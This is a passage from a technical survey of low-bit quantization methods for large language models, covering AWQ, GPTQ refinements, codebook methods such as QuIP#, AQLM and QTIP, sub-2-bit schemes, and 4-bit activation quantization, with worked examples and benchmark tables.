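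Storing some channels at 16 bits and the rest at 3 slows down the hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching input by s. Without rounding, the two changes cancel. With rounding, the error in the output is

step × (rounding error in steps) × x / s

The rounding error averages a quarter of a step regardless of the weight's size. If scaling weights by s does not make them the largest in their groups, the step stays the same and the error shrinks by a factor of s.

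Suppose a weight of 0.28 is multiplied by an input of 10, and the grid has a step of 0.2. Rounding the weight to 0.2 changes the output from 2.8 to 2.0. With s = 2, the weight is doubled to 0.56 and rounds to 0.6, the input is halved to 5, and the output is 3.0. Scaling in effect halves the grid step for this channel, so the largest possible output error falls from 1 to 0.5. The error from an individual weight may shrink by more than half, as it does here from 0.8 to 0.2, or not at all.

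Too much scaling harms the other weights. When Lin and colleagues scaled the top 1% of OPT-6.7B's channels by 2, the step changed in 8.2% of groups and perplexity fell to 11.92. Scaling by 4 changed the step in 21.2% of groups, and perplexity rose again to 12.36 because the other weights in those groups now had a coarser grid. AWQ therefore sets each channel's factor to its average activation size raised to a power α, tries values of α between 0 and 1, and keeps the one with the smallest output error. It also clips extreme weights. The software can usually merge the division by the scaling factor into the preceding operation, so it adds no computation when the model runs. Scaling can protect only about one channel per group, and without groups AWQ did clearly worse than keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits.

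Lin and colleagues relied mainly on perplexity. Their WikiText2 results for the first LLaMA models, which Meta released in early 2023, were as follows, with groups of 128 throughout:

| Model and bits | 16-bit | RTN | GPTQ | GPTQ, reordered | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 4-bit | 5.68 | 5.96 | 6.22 | 5.83 | 5.78 |
| LLaMA-7B, 3-bit | 5.68 | 7.01 | 8.81 | 6.53 | 6.35 |
| LLaMA-65B, 4-bit | 3.53 | 3.67 | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.62 |
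| LLaMA-65B, 3-bit | 3.53 | 4.24 | 4.17 | 4.21 | 3.95 |

AWQ has the lowest perplexity in every row, though the differences are small at 4 bits. "Reordered" refers to an option that changes the order in which GPTQ rounds the columns. On LLaMA-7B, this option took GPTQ from worse than plain rounding to better, so order can matter more than Frantar and colleagues had found on earlier models.

The AWQ paper's zero-shot tests include image captioning with OpenFlamingo-9B, a model that combines a language model with image inputs. At 16 bits, its captions scored 63.7 for agreement with human captions. With the language part at 4 bits, they scored 62.6 with AWQ, 60.2 with round-to-nearest and 59.7 with GPTQ. At 3 bits, the scores were 56.3, 46.1 and 29.8, respectively. GPTQ's low scores fit the paper's explanation that it can overfit its calibration text. In another test, 3-bit versions of OPT-6.7B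 were calibrated on medical abstracts and tested on company emails, and vice versa. Compared with calibration on matching text, perplexity rose by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ.

The two methods can be combined. With 2-bit weights in groups of 64, OPT-13B had a perplexity of about 29,000 with round-to-nearest, 16.8 with GPTQ alone, and 14.6 with both methods, compared with 11.5 at 16 bits.

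### A correction to GPTQ at 3 bits

*First-Order Error Matters* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOEM, a refinement of GPTQ that changes the compensation step. GPTQ's formula assumes that the loss has zero gradient at the current weights, meaning that a tiny change to them would neither raise nor lower it. This is roughly true of a fully trained model, but as GPTQ works through the columns, the remaining weights drift from their trained values, and Zheng and colleagues argue that the gradient then becomes too large to ignore. They estimate it by multiplying the drift by H and a damping factor of 0.1. H cancels when this estimate enters the update formula, so the correction needs little extra computation. In effect, each step also pulls the unrounded weights a tenth of the way back toward their original values.

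This argument is puzzling because GPTQ's shift already minimizes the layer-output error on the calibration text at each step, so the gradient of that error with respect to the remaining weights is zero. Staying near the original weights probably helps because the quantized weights then fit the calibration text less closely.

The tests used 3-bit weights in groups of 128 and averaged three runs with different calibration samples. The scores cover the usual five tasks plus BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would average 37.5% across the six tasks.

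| Model | 16-bit | RTN | GPTQ | FOEM | Retention with FOEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 70.7 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 91% |

FOEM's gain over GPTQ on Llama3-8B is moderate and appears on all five of the usual tasks. On Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, the gain of 0.2 points comes from BoolQ, where FOEM scored 81.7% and GPTQ 76.9%. Without BoolQ, GPTQ would average 66.1% and FOEM 65.5%. At 4 bits, there was little left to improve. On Llama3-8B, round-to-nearest averaged 69.8%, GPTQ 69.6% and FOEM 70.0%. *G²PTQ* (2026) extends this work with a more general form of gradient compensation.

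### Even grids at 2 bits

Yan, Bao and colleagues (2026) designed D²Quant for weights below 4 bits. It adds two corrections that take up almost no storage. The first gives an extra scale to each column of the down-projection, the matrix that shrinks a transformer layer's widened intermediate values back to normal size and is especially sensitive to rounding. Each column multiplies one output of the preceding up-projection, and that output already has its own scale, so the software can merge the two scales and store one number. D²Quant finds the extra scales over 15 rounds, each of which computes the best scales for the current rounded weights and then rounds again with the new scales.

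Yan and colleagues noticed that rounding the attention weights moves the average output of the next normalization layer in a consistent direction. As a second correction, they measure this shift on calibration text and add a constant to cancel it. If the error in one output has mean μ and variance σ², its expected square is μ² + σ², and the constant removes the μ² term.

With 2-bit weights, D²Quant averaged 57.22% on seven tasks for Qwen3-8B, against 54.05% for the best baseline, GPTQ with a Hadamard rotation, and 68.31% at full precision. The tasks are the usual five, OpenBookQA and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would average 35.7%, so retention rose from 56% to 66%. Results for other models varied widely:

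| Model | 16-bit | Best baseline | D²Quant | Retention, best baseline | Retention, D²Quant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.31 | 54.05 | 57.22 | 56% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.34 | 59.71 | 61.45 | 67% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.05 | 62.09 | 64.56 | 73% | 79% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.15 | 46.61 | 46.45 | 34% | 33% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 69.09 | 46.55 | 51.04 | 32% | 46% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 73.95 | 55.08 | 55.91 | 51% | 53% |

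The choice of model made more difference than the choice between D²Quant and its closest rival. Qwen3-8B kept twice as much of its above-chance accuracy as LLaMA-3-8B, although their 16-bit scores are almost equal. Four of the six 2-bit versions of LLaMA-3-8B scored exactly 52.71% on RTE, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question. Adding rotation to GPTQ raised Qwen3-8B's average by 6.2 points but lowered LLaMA-3-8B's by 1.5.

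Most of D²Quant's gain in accuracy came from the column scales. On Qwen3-8B, they alone raised average accuracy from 53.94% to 57.21%. The mean correction alone raised it to 54.63%, and the two together raised it to 57.22%. Accuracy also depended on the amount of calibration data, with the full method scoring 52.51% with 16 samples and 57.80% with either 64 or 256.

In *SEPTQ*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) keep some weights at high precision, which AWQ avoided. They score each weight by how much rounding it would increase the layer's output error, even after the other weights in its row are adjusted to compensate. They leave the highest-scoring 1% of weights in each matrix unrounded and apply GPTQ's procedure to the rest. They estimate the extra storage at 0.1 bit per weight and call the result a 2.1-bit model. The true figure is probably higher, because keeping 1% of the weights at 16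 bits instead of 2 adds 0.14 bits per weight, and recording their positions adds at least 0.08 more.

The zero-shot tests used the first LLaMA models and the usual five benchmarks, on which random guessing averages 35%. QuIP, the stronger baseline, applies random rotations to the weights before rounding.

| Model | 16-bit | GPTQ, 2-bit | QuIP, 2-bit | SEPTQ, "2.1-bit" | Retention with SEPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
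| LLaMA-7B | 62.2 | 35.2 | 44.5 | 48.9 | 51% |
| LLaMA-13B | 66.0 | 35.7 | 51.6 | 59.6 | 80% |
| LLaMA-30B | 67.3 | 35.1 | 54.8 | 63.1 | 87% |

At a nominal 3.1 bits, SEPTQ kept between 94% and 98% of the original zero-shot accuracy. Liu and colleagues concede that SEPTQ's extra storage makes the comparison look "a little unfair". They repeated the comparison with only 0.1% of the weights unrounded, and SEPTQ still beat both baselines, but they report only perplexity for that test. GPTQ also appears to have run without groups. Groups of 128 weights would have added about 0.14 bits per weight, less than SEPTQ's overhead, and might have raised GPTQ's accuracy well above chance.

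SEPTQ's 87% on LLaMA-30B is also weak evidence of how well the method would work on a model from 2025 or 2026. The first LLaMA models date from 2023, and later ones can be harder to quantize. In Zheng and colleagues' 3-bit tests, round-to-nearest kept 86% of Llama2-7B's above-chance accuracy but only 59% of Llama3-8B's, while GPTQ kept 88% and 81%, respectively.

### How far method papers can be trusted

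Within one of these papers, the methods usually share the same models, calibration text and scoring rule. A large gap, such as the 8 points between SEPTQ and QuIP on LLaMA-13B, is therefore good evidence that one method beat another in that setup. It is much weaker evidence about which method is best in general, because the new method's designers also chose the baselines. Yan and colleagues discuss codebook methods, which are among the strongest at 2 bits, but don't compare D²Quant with them, so the "best baseline" in their results is the best of five even-grid methods.

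Authors also know their own method better than its rivals and have more reason to tune it. Yan and colleagues tried several numbers of iterations and calibration samples on Qwen3-8B, using the same benchmarks as in their main comparison. Publication adds another bias, since a new method that performs worse than GPTQ is unlikely to become a paper.

Even a familiar baseline can vary greatly from one paper to the next. Yan and colleagues quantize LLaMA-3-8B to 2 bits with GPTQ, calibrating on 128 samples of WikiText2, and report a WikiText2 perplexity of 17.3. Huang and colleagues, whose scores appeared in the first section, also used 128 WikiText2 samples but report about 210. Both teams report about 6.1 for the 16-bit model, so the difference must come from how they ran GPTQ. D²Quant's perplexity of 11.9 is a moderate improvement over GPTQ if the baseline is 17.3, but an enormous one if it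 is 210.

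## Method papers: codebooks for 2-bit weights

GPTQ, AWQ and their successors round each weight to a value on an evenly spaced grid. Codebook methods replace each block of weights with a short vector from a fixed list and store only that vector's position in the list. At 2 bits, codebook methods have usually kept much more zero-shot accuracy than even grids, although the best results on small models also needed some training after rounding.

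### Why rounding weights together helps

Two weights at 2 bits each have 4 bits between them, enough for 16 pairs of values. If each weight is quantized separately to one of four values, the 16 pairs form a square grid. For Gaussian weights, even with the best four values for a single weight, only about 11% of all pairs are rounded to the four corners of the grid, while 45% are rounded to the four points in the middle. In a codebook, the 16 points can be placed freely, so the corner points can be moved inward, where more of the weights lie.

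The mismatch grows with the size of the block. Eight Gaussian weights with variance 1 typically form a vector of length √8 = 2.8, but the corners of the eight-dimensional grid lie 4.3 from the centre. A codebook can also use rounder cells, where a cell is the region that rounds to one point. Grid cells are boxes with distant corners, so their average error is higher than that of rounder cells with the same volume.

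In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) measured these gains on trained weights. The table gives the squared error at 2 bits as a share of the sum of the squared weights, averaged over 20 matrices. The last four columns use rotated weights and the best codebook for blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 weights, respectively.

| Model | Even grid, groups of 128 | Same grid, rotated weights | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
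|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.264 | 0.250 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.101 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Rotation alone helps a little. Choosing the four quantization values well halves the error, and quantizing weights in blocks of eight instead of one at a time removes about another third.

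Codebook size limits how many weights can be quantized together. At 2 bits per weight, a codebook for eight weights has 65,536 vectors, and one for 16 weights would have more than four billion. The processor reads from the codebook for every block it decodes, so the codebook has to fit in a small, fast cache. QuIP#, AQLM and QTIP deal with this limit in different ways.

### QuIP#

QuIP, a method from 2023, multiplied each weight matrix on both sides by random orthogonal matrices and then rounded one weight at a time, with a procedure equivalent to GPTQ's. Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024), in *QuIP#*, switched to the faster random Hadamard rotation and added a codebook. For one layer, the procedure is as follows:

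1. Flip the signs of randomly chosen rows and columns of the weight matrix, apply a Hadamard transform in both directions, and change H to match. The record of the signs adds less than 0.01 bits per weight.
2. Take the next eight columns, so that each row contributes a block of eight weights. Shift these weights to compensate for errors in the blocks already rounded, as GPTQ does for single weights.
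3. Replace each block with the nearest of 65,536 codebook vectors and store its 16-bit index.

The codebook comes from the E8 lattice, which consists of all vectors of eight integers, or of eight half-integers such as 1/2 and −3/2, whose sum is even. This lattice gives the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions. The lattice's symmetry also makes the codebook compact. Of the 16 bits in an index, 8 select one of 256 stored vectors of positive half-integers, 7 give the signs of the first seven entries, and 1 determines whether to add 1/4 to every entry or subtract it. The eighth sign needs no bit because it is determined by the requirement that the sum be even before the 1/4 shift.

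For example, the stored vector might contain eight entries of 1/2, and the sign bits might make the first three negative. If the eighth entry were positive, the sum would be 1, which is odd, so it must be negative. Adding 1/4 to every entry gives (−1/4, −1/4, −1/4, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, −1/4). The stored table takes 1 KiB, whereas a plain list of all 65,536 vectors would need 1 MiB.

QuIP# also includes fine-tuning. After quantizing one layer in a transformer block, the software adjusts the layers of that block that are still unquantized, so that they compensate for the error. Once every layer is quantized, it tunes the remaining parameters across the whole model, including the stored signs, which may now take any real value. Tseng and colleagues measured what each part contributes to WikiText2 perplexity at 2 bits:

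| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 5.12 | 4.57 | 3.12 |
| QuIP | – | 13.5 | 5.90 |
| Hadamard rotation, weights rounded singly | 11.2 | 7.04 | 4.58 |
| With the E8 codebook | 8.22 | 6.06 | 4.16 |
| With the codebook and fine-tuning | 6.19 | 5.35 | 3.91 |

On the 7B model, fine-tuning reduced the loss per token about as much as the codebook did.

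### AQLM

AQLM, also from 2024, learns its codebooks from the weights of each layer. Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*, describe its central idea, which is to represent a group of weights, usually eight, as the sum of several vectors, one from each codebook. With two codebooks of 256 vectors each, 512 stored vectors produce 65,536 possible sums. Each group of eight weights then needs two 8-bit indices, or 2 bits per weight, plus the storage for the codebooks.

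Choosing the vectors jointly can give a smaller error than choosing them one at a time. Suppose a group has two weights, 0.9 and −0.3. One codebook contains (1.0, 0.0) and (0.6, −0.6), and the other contains (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.2, −0.4). The closest vector in the first codebook is (1.0, 0.0), and adding its best partner, (−0.2, −0.4), gives (0.8, −0.4). Starting from the more distant (0.6, −0.6) and adding (0.3, 0.3) gives exactly (0.9, −0.3).

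AQLM starts with codebooks made by clustering the weights. It then alternates between running a beam search for better combinations of codebook vectors and adjusting the vectors by gradient descent, until the layer's output error stops falling appreciably. The beam search keeps several promising combinations at each step.

The best-known 2-bit AQLM scores, which Tseng and colleagues chose for comparison, come from a version that has one codebook of 65,536 vectors per layer and therefore doesn't sum vectors from several codebooks. This codebook is more flexible than a lattice but takes up 1 MiB, too much for the fastest cache on current processors.

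Drop-by-Drop, by Babaoglu and colleagues, also represents weights as sums of codebook entries. It uses five codebooks of one bit per weight each, and the user can drop the last one or two to save memory. Ordinary AQLM models fail when codebooks are dropped, because their codebooks have no order of importance. Drop-by-Drop avoids this by penalising the error of partial sums as well as the full sum during calibration, so the first three codebooks already form a usable model. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity on C4 was 8.63 at 5 bits, 9.38 at 4 and 11.53 at 3. For Qwen2.5-32B it was 8.79, 8.98 and 9.49. At 4 and 5 bits, average accuracy on the usual five tasks closely matched that of AQLM models made separately for each size. The tests stop at 3 bits, so these results don't show whether the same set of codebooks would also work at 2.

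### QTIP

An ordinary codebook for 2-bit weights quadruples in size with each weight added to a block. In QTIP, Tseng and colleagues replace this codebook with a trellis, a network of states in which each state stands for a value and leads to only a few others. They encode a long sequence of weights as a path through the trellis, and the file stores which transition the path takes at each step.

Their illustration has four states and 1 bit per weight. States 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for the values 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. Each step drops the first bit of the state and appends a new one, so 00 and 10 lead to 00 or 01, while 01 and 11 lead to 10 or 11. To find the best walk, QTIP uses the Viterbi algorithm:

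1. For every state, compute the squared difference between its value and the first weight.
2. For the next weight, compare the two states that lead into each state, keep the one with the lower total, and add the new squared difference.
3. After the last weight, choose the state with the lowest total and trace the walk back to its start.

For the weights 0.45, 0.80 and 0.10, the running totals are:

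| State | Value | After 0.45 | After 0.80 | After 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 | 0.1825 |
| 01 | 0.1 | 0.1225 | 0.4925 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.1225 | 0.0225 | 0.7625 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 0.0225 | 0.2725 | 0.3125 |

State 01 has the lowest final total, and tracing back from it gives the walk 11, 10, 01, which gives the values 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. A method that took the nearest available value at each step would start with 0.5. It could not move from state 00 to 0.8, so it would continue with 0.5 and 0.1 and end with an error of 0.0925, four times as large.

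The file needs the starting state, 11, and one bit for each turn, 0 and 1, which makes 1101. Here the last bit equals the first, so the file can omit it and store three weights in three bits. QTIP searches only for walks whose final bits repeat their first bits in this way.

The full QTIP method has 65,536 states. Each 2-bit weight selects one of four exits from the current state, and each walk covers 256 weights. The search time grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas an exhaustive search would compare 2⁵¹² combinations. To avoid storing a large table of values, QTIP scrambles the 16 bits of each state into a pseudorandom number with a roughly Gaussian distribution, which takes at most four processor instructions per weight. A hybrid version looks up part of the result in a 2 KiB table, whose entries can be adjusted by fine-tuning. Each value depends only on a short window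 of neighbouring bits, so the processor can decode many weights in parallel.

QTIP keeps QuIP#'s rotation and error compensation and changes only the code. On Llama-2-7B at 2 bits, without fine-tuning, this lowered WikiText2 perplexity from 8.22 to 6.82. With only 256 states, perplexity was 7.83.

### Zero-shot accuracy at 2 bits

The QTIP paper compares all three methods on Llama 2, a 2023 model family, using four of the usual five tasks. Random guessing averages 37.5% on these four. The 2-bit models in the table had some fine-tuning unless marked otherwise.

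| Model and method | Bits | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | PIQA | WinoGrande | Average | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16 | 40.0 | 69.3 | 78.5 | 67.3 | 63.8 | |
| AQLM | 2.02 | 32.8 | 63.7 | 74.8 | 65.7 | 59.3 | 83% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 35.2 | 65.3 | 75.4 | 64.9 | 60.2 | 86% |
| QTIP, not fine-tuned | 2 | 32.9 | 61.9 | 74.5 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 80% |
| QTIP | 2 | 35.7 | 65.6 | 75.9 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 87% |
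| Llama-2-70B | 16 | 51.1 | 77.7 | 81.1 | 77.0 | 71.7 | |
| AQLM | 2.07 | 47.9 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 75.9 | 70.5 | 96% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 47.6 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 94% |
| QTIP, not fine-tuned | 2 | 48.0 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 70.6 | 97% |
| QTIP | 2 | 48.0 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 95% |

The models without fine-tuning come from a separate test with its own baselines, which differ from those shown by at most 0.1 points on any task. They use computed values instead of the hybrid table, but this hardly affects the comparison because the two codes had almost the same perplexity on Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning (6.82 and 6.83). Fine-tuning therefore seems to explain most of the rise from 80% to 87% on the 7B model. It did not improve accuracy on the 70B model.

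The gaps between the three codebook methods are small. Tseng and colleagues warn that even 16-bit scores can differ by up to half a point between runs, and their own 2-bit Llama-2-70B averaged 70.6% in the QuIP# paper but 69.7% in the QTIP paper. Older methods score much lower. In the QuIP# paper's 2-bit tests, QuIP kept 2% of Llama-2-7B's above-chance accuracy, and OmniQuant, an even-grid method with learned adjustments, kept 15%. On Llama-2-70B, QuIP kept 65% and OmniQuant kept 41%.

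Both papers list a PIQA score of 73.5% for the 16-bit Llama-2-13B, which is probably a misprint. The QTIP paper reports 78.7% elsewhere. Against the lower figure, 2-bit quantization would appear to improve the model's score by almost four points.

Llama 3, from 2024, gave mixed results. These are QTIP's averages on the same four tasks:

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Retention at 2 bits |
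|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 66.9 | 89% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.5 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 48.2 | 27% |

The 8B result is much better than the near-guessing scores that Huang and colleagues found for GPTQ at 2 bits. The 70B model, however, fell from 86.9% to 35.2% on ARC-Easy and from 82.4% to 57.1% on PIQA. It lost much less on WinoGrande (from 80.3% to 72.6%) and on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions (from 85.3% to 83.6%). Perplexity was a poor indicator of the larger drops. The 2-bit 70B model's WikiText2 perplexity of 4.97 was lower than the 5.54 of the unquantized 8B model, which scored 80.1% on ARC-Easy.

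QuIP# kept only 63% of Llama-3-70B's above-chance accuracy even at 4 bits, so a shortage of bits is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues note that rounding methods that rely on H generally do worse on Llama 3. However, large models in this family do not always collapse. On ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA, 2-bit QTIP kept 91% of the above-chance accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 95% for the 70B version and 97% for the 405B version. The 405B baseline already had some layers at 8 bits.

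### Newer methods at 2 bits and below

Sukthanker and colleagues tested a more recent codebook method, YAQA, which can use QTIP's trellis. It rounds weights to limit the change in the whole model's output probabilities, not just each layer's output. On Phi-4-mini, the 16-bit model averaged 71.0% over seven question-answering tasks, where guessing scores about 29%. At 2 bits, SpinQuant, an even-grid method with learned rotations, scored about the same as guessing. EfficientQAT, which trains the quantized model, reached 57.3%, and YAQA reached 61.8% without further training. A short training stage that changed only the codebook values raised YAQA's score to 63.8%. Sukthanker and colleagues describe this as retaining 90% of the original accuracy, but subtracting the guessing score from both results lowers the figure to 83%.

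*R2Q* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an uneven grid without a codebook over many weights, building each 2-bit value from two 1-bit steps. It replaces every weight in a group with plus or minus the group's average magnitude, then does the same with the remaining errors. For Gaussian weights with variance 1, this gives the values ±0.32 and ±1.28 and a squared error of 0.13, close to the 0.118 of the best quantizer that handles weights one at a time.

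R2Q is a QAT method that trains the model to imitate its 16-bit original. The first LLaMA-7B averaged 64.5% over the usual five tasks at 16 bits. Quantized by R2Q with groups of 256, it averaged 52.6%, or 60% retention, at about 2.13 bits per weight if each scale takes 16 bits. BitDistiller, an earlier QAT method, averaged 51.5% with groups of 128. The gap was wider with one group per row, where R2Q averaged 51.3% and BitDistiller averaged 35.3%, which is about the level of guessing.

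Going below 2 bits, Yan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *PT2-LLM*, allow each weight only three values. They alternate between finding the best scale and offset for each row of a block and reassigning the weights, usually for about ten rounds. A final step refits the scale and offset to the layer's output on calibration text. Their method, PT²-LLM, needs no gradient-based training. The paper reports a size of 1.58 bits per weight, but a 16-bit scale and offset for every 128 weights would raise the total to about 1.83. Averages over the usual five tasks were:

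| Model | 16-bit | PT²-LLM | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 64.6 | 46.7 | 40% |
| Llama-2-70B | 72.4 | 59.8 | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.7 | 38.6 | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 65.5 | 46.6 | 38% |

Yan and colleagues compare PT²-LLM with even-grid and mixed-precision methods, which it often beats, but not with QuIP# or QTIP. PT²-LLM saves a few tenths of a bit per weight but loses much more accuracy than QTIP. On the four tasks in the Llama 2 comparison, it kept 32% of Llama-2-7B's above-chance accuracy, while QTIP kept 80% without fine-tuning.

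Methods that claim 1-bit weights often use much more storage. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, counted scales, masks and other extra data and found 2.88 bits per weight for BiLLM, 2.51 for ARB-LLM, 3.25 for HBLLM and 3.50 for STBLLM. Their own method, AF1, replaces each weight matrix with a product of two matrices that contain only 1 and −1:

W ≈ diag(a) × A × diag(m) × B × diag(b)

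Here a, m and b are lists of scales, stored as ordinary numbers. If W is n by n, A is n by r, and B is r by n, then A and B together hold 2nr signs. Setting r to n/2 therefore uses one bit per original weight, plus a little for the scales. Each weight becomes a scaled sum of r signed numbers, so it can take many more than two values. AF1 assigns a larger r to layers where compression raises the model's loss most. Finally, it trains only the scales to match the original model's output.

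The averages below cover HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, both parts of ARC, and two versions of LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Random guessing would average 25%, because it almost never succeeds on LAMBADA.

| Model | 16-bit | HBLLM, 3.25 bits | AF1, 2.5 bits | AF1, 1 bit | Retention, AF1 at 2.5 bits | Retention, AF1 at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.5 | 55.4 | 67.4 | 45.5 | 89% | 43% |
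| LLaMA-3-70B | 79.1 | 53.2 | 72.3 | 61.8 | 87% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.1 | 54.8 | 68.0 | 54.8 | 97% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.5 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.6 | 95% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.4 | 67.3 | 72.5 | 64.3 | 100% | 83% |

Round-to-nearest at 1 bit scored between 24.9% and 25.8% on these models, about the level of guessing, while AF1 retained a substantial share of the original accuracy. Small models still lose a lot of accuracy. The 1-bit figure applies only to the layers that AF1 compresses. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B shrank from 29.51 GB to 2.92 GB, an average of about 1.6 bits per weight over the whole model.

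### Time, speed and fine-tuning

Better codes need not slow a model down, but a large codebook can. Tseng and colleagues measured the following speeds, in tokens per second, for a single user on an RTX 6000 Ada graphics card. The three codebook methods all used about 2 bits per weight:

| Model | Unquantized, 16-bit | AQLM | QuIP# | QTIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 55.9 | 81.5 | 186 | 188 |
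| Llama-2-70B | does not fit | 8.78 | 22.2 | 23.5 |

QTIP's 3.4-fold speedup over the 16-bit model was smaller than its eightfold reduction in bits. AQLM's speed depends on the hardware and software. In the QuIP# paper's test of Llama-2-7B on an RTX 4090, AQLM produced 20.6 tokens per second, compared with 33.1 for the unquantized model and 106.3 for QuIP#.

Conversion times vary widely. On LLaMA-7B, PT²-LLM took 32 minutes and GPTQ took 21. AF1 took 5.9 GPU-hours on LLaMA-2-7B, and fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with QuIP# takes about 50 GPU-hours. Codebook methods may also use more calibration data. For Llama 2, QTIP estimated H from 6,144 sequences of 2,048 tokens, 48 times as much text as the 128 sequences common in GPTQ tests. The extra data may account for some of QTIP's advantage.

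Fine-tuning, which Tseng and colleagues call a hybrid between PTQ and full QAT, makes the label "post-training" less informative. For Phi-4-mini at 2 bits, Sukthanker and colleagues estimate memory needs of 1 GB for plain PTQ, 9 GB for training the codebook values against the 16-bit model, and 53.8 GB for training every weight. The codebook training used about half the computation of BitDistiller, but roughly 16 times that of EfficientQAT, which scored 6.5 points lower. QAT methods have also begun to use codebooks. *E8-QAT* (2026), which appeared in the same month as *Beyond 4 bits*, uses lattice codebooks in 2-bit training.

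## Method papers: quantizing activations as well as weights

GPTQ, AWQ and the codebook methods round only the weights. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well lets a chip multiply 4-bit numbers directly, but plain rounding with one scale per token reduces many models to chance accuracy. Most methods that use 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) therefore transform the activations first to shrink their outliers. Newer chips also support number formats that help by giving every 16 or 32 values their own scale. In a January 2026 comparison that used one of these formats, the best method kept 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's above-chance accuracy, compared with 90% for plain rounding.

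### Why activations are harder to round

Activation outliers are far larger than weight outliers. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) reports activation outliers up to about 100 times the average value. Common 4-bit integer methods give all the activations of one token a shared scale, equal to the largest magnitude divided by 7. If most values are near 1 and one is 70, the scale is 10, and every value with magnitude below 5 rounds to 0.

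A separate scale for each channel would contain the damage, because the outliers keep to a few channels. The arithmetic stands in the way. A chip computes one output as

y ≈ s_w × s_x × Σ q_w q_x

where q_w and q_x are the 4-bit integers for weights and activations, and s_w and s_x are their scales. Both scales stand outside the sum, so the chip adds up integer products and rescales the total once. Scales that varied between channels would have to go inside the sum, which most hardware does not support.

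Because activations depend on the input, the software also has to round them on the spot, usually to the nearest value.

*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy LLaMA-2-7B loses when its activations are quantized as well as its weights. At 16 bits, the model averaged 66.9% over eight commonsense tasks, where guessing gives about 35.4%. With GPTQ, it averaged 64.9% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8), but only 36.8% with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W4A4). Since both tests used 4-bit weights, the collapse at W4A4 came from reducing the activations to 4 bits.

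### What 4-bit multiplication gains

The speedup is largest in prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) timed single transformer blocks on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Prefill was about twice as fast as at 16 bits for LLaMA2-7B and up to 3.3 times as fast for LLaMA2-70B.

Text generation speeds up less than prefill. *FlatQuant* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2.3-fold speedup for prefill and 1.76-fold for generation when LLaMA-2-7B handled 64 requests at once. With fewer than 16 requests, generation was slower than at 16 bits because the extra rounding took more time than quantization saved. On newer chips that multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers, Egiazarian and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B up to 2.2 times as fast on a B200 and nearly 4 times as fast on an RTX 5090.

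Many W4A4 methods also round the KV cache, the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. Ashkboos and colleagues quantized the weights, activations and cache to 4 bits, which cut peak memory during generation by a factor of 3.6 to 3.9.

### How a transform and its inverse cancel

Rotations are not the only transforms that cancel. For any invertible matrix T, Wx = (WT⁻¹)(Tx), so a method can use whichever T makes the weights and activations easiest to round. Suppose a layer has the weights and inputs

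W = [1, 3; 2, −4]  and  x = (14, 0.8)

where the semicolon separates the rows. The outputs are 14 + 2.4 = 16.4 and 28 − 3.2 = 24.8. Now let T replace the two inputs with their sum and their difference:

T = [1, 1; 1, −1]  and  T⁻¹ = [½, ½; ½, −½]

WT⁻¹ = [2, −1; −1, 3]  and  Tx = (14.8, 13.2)

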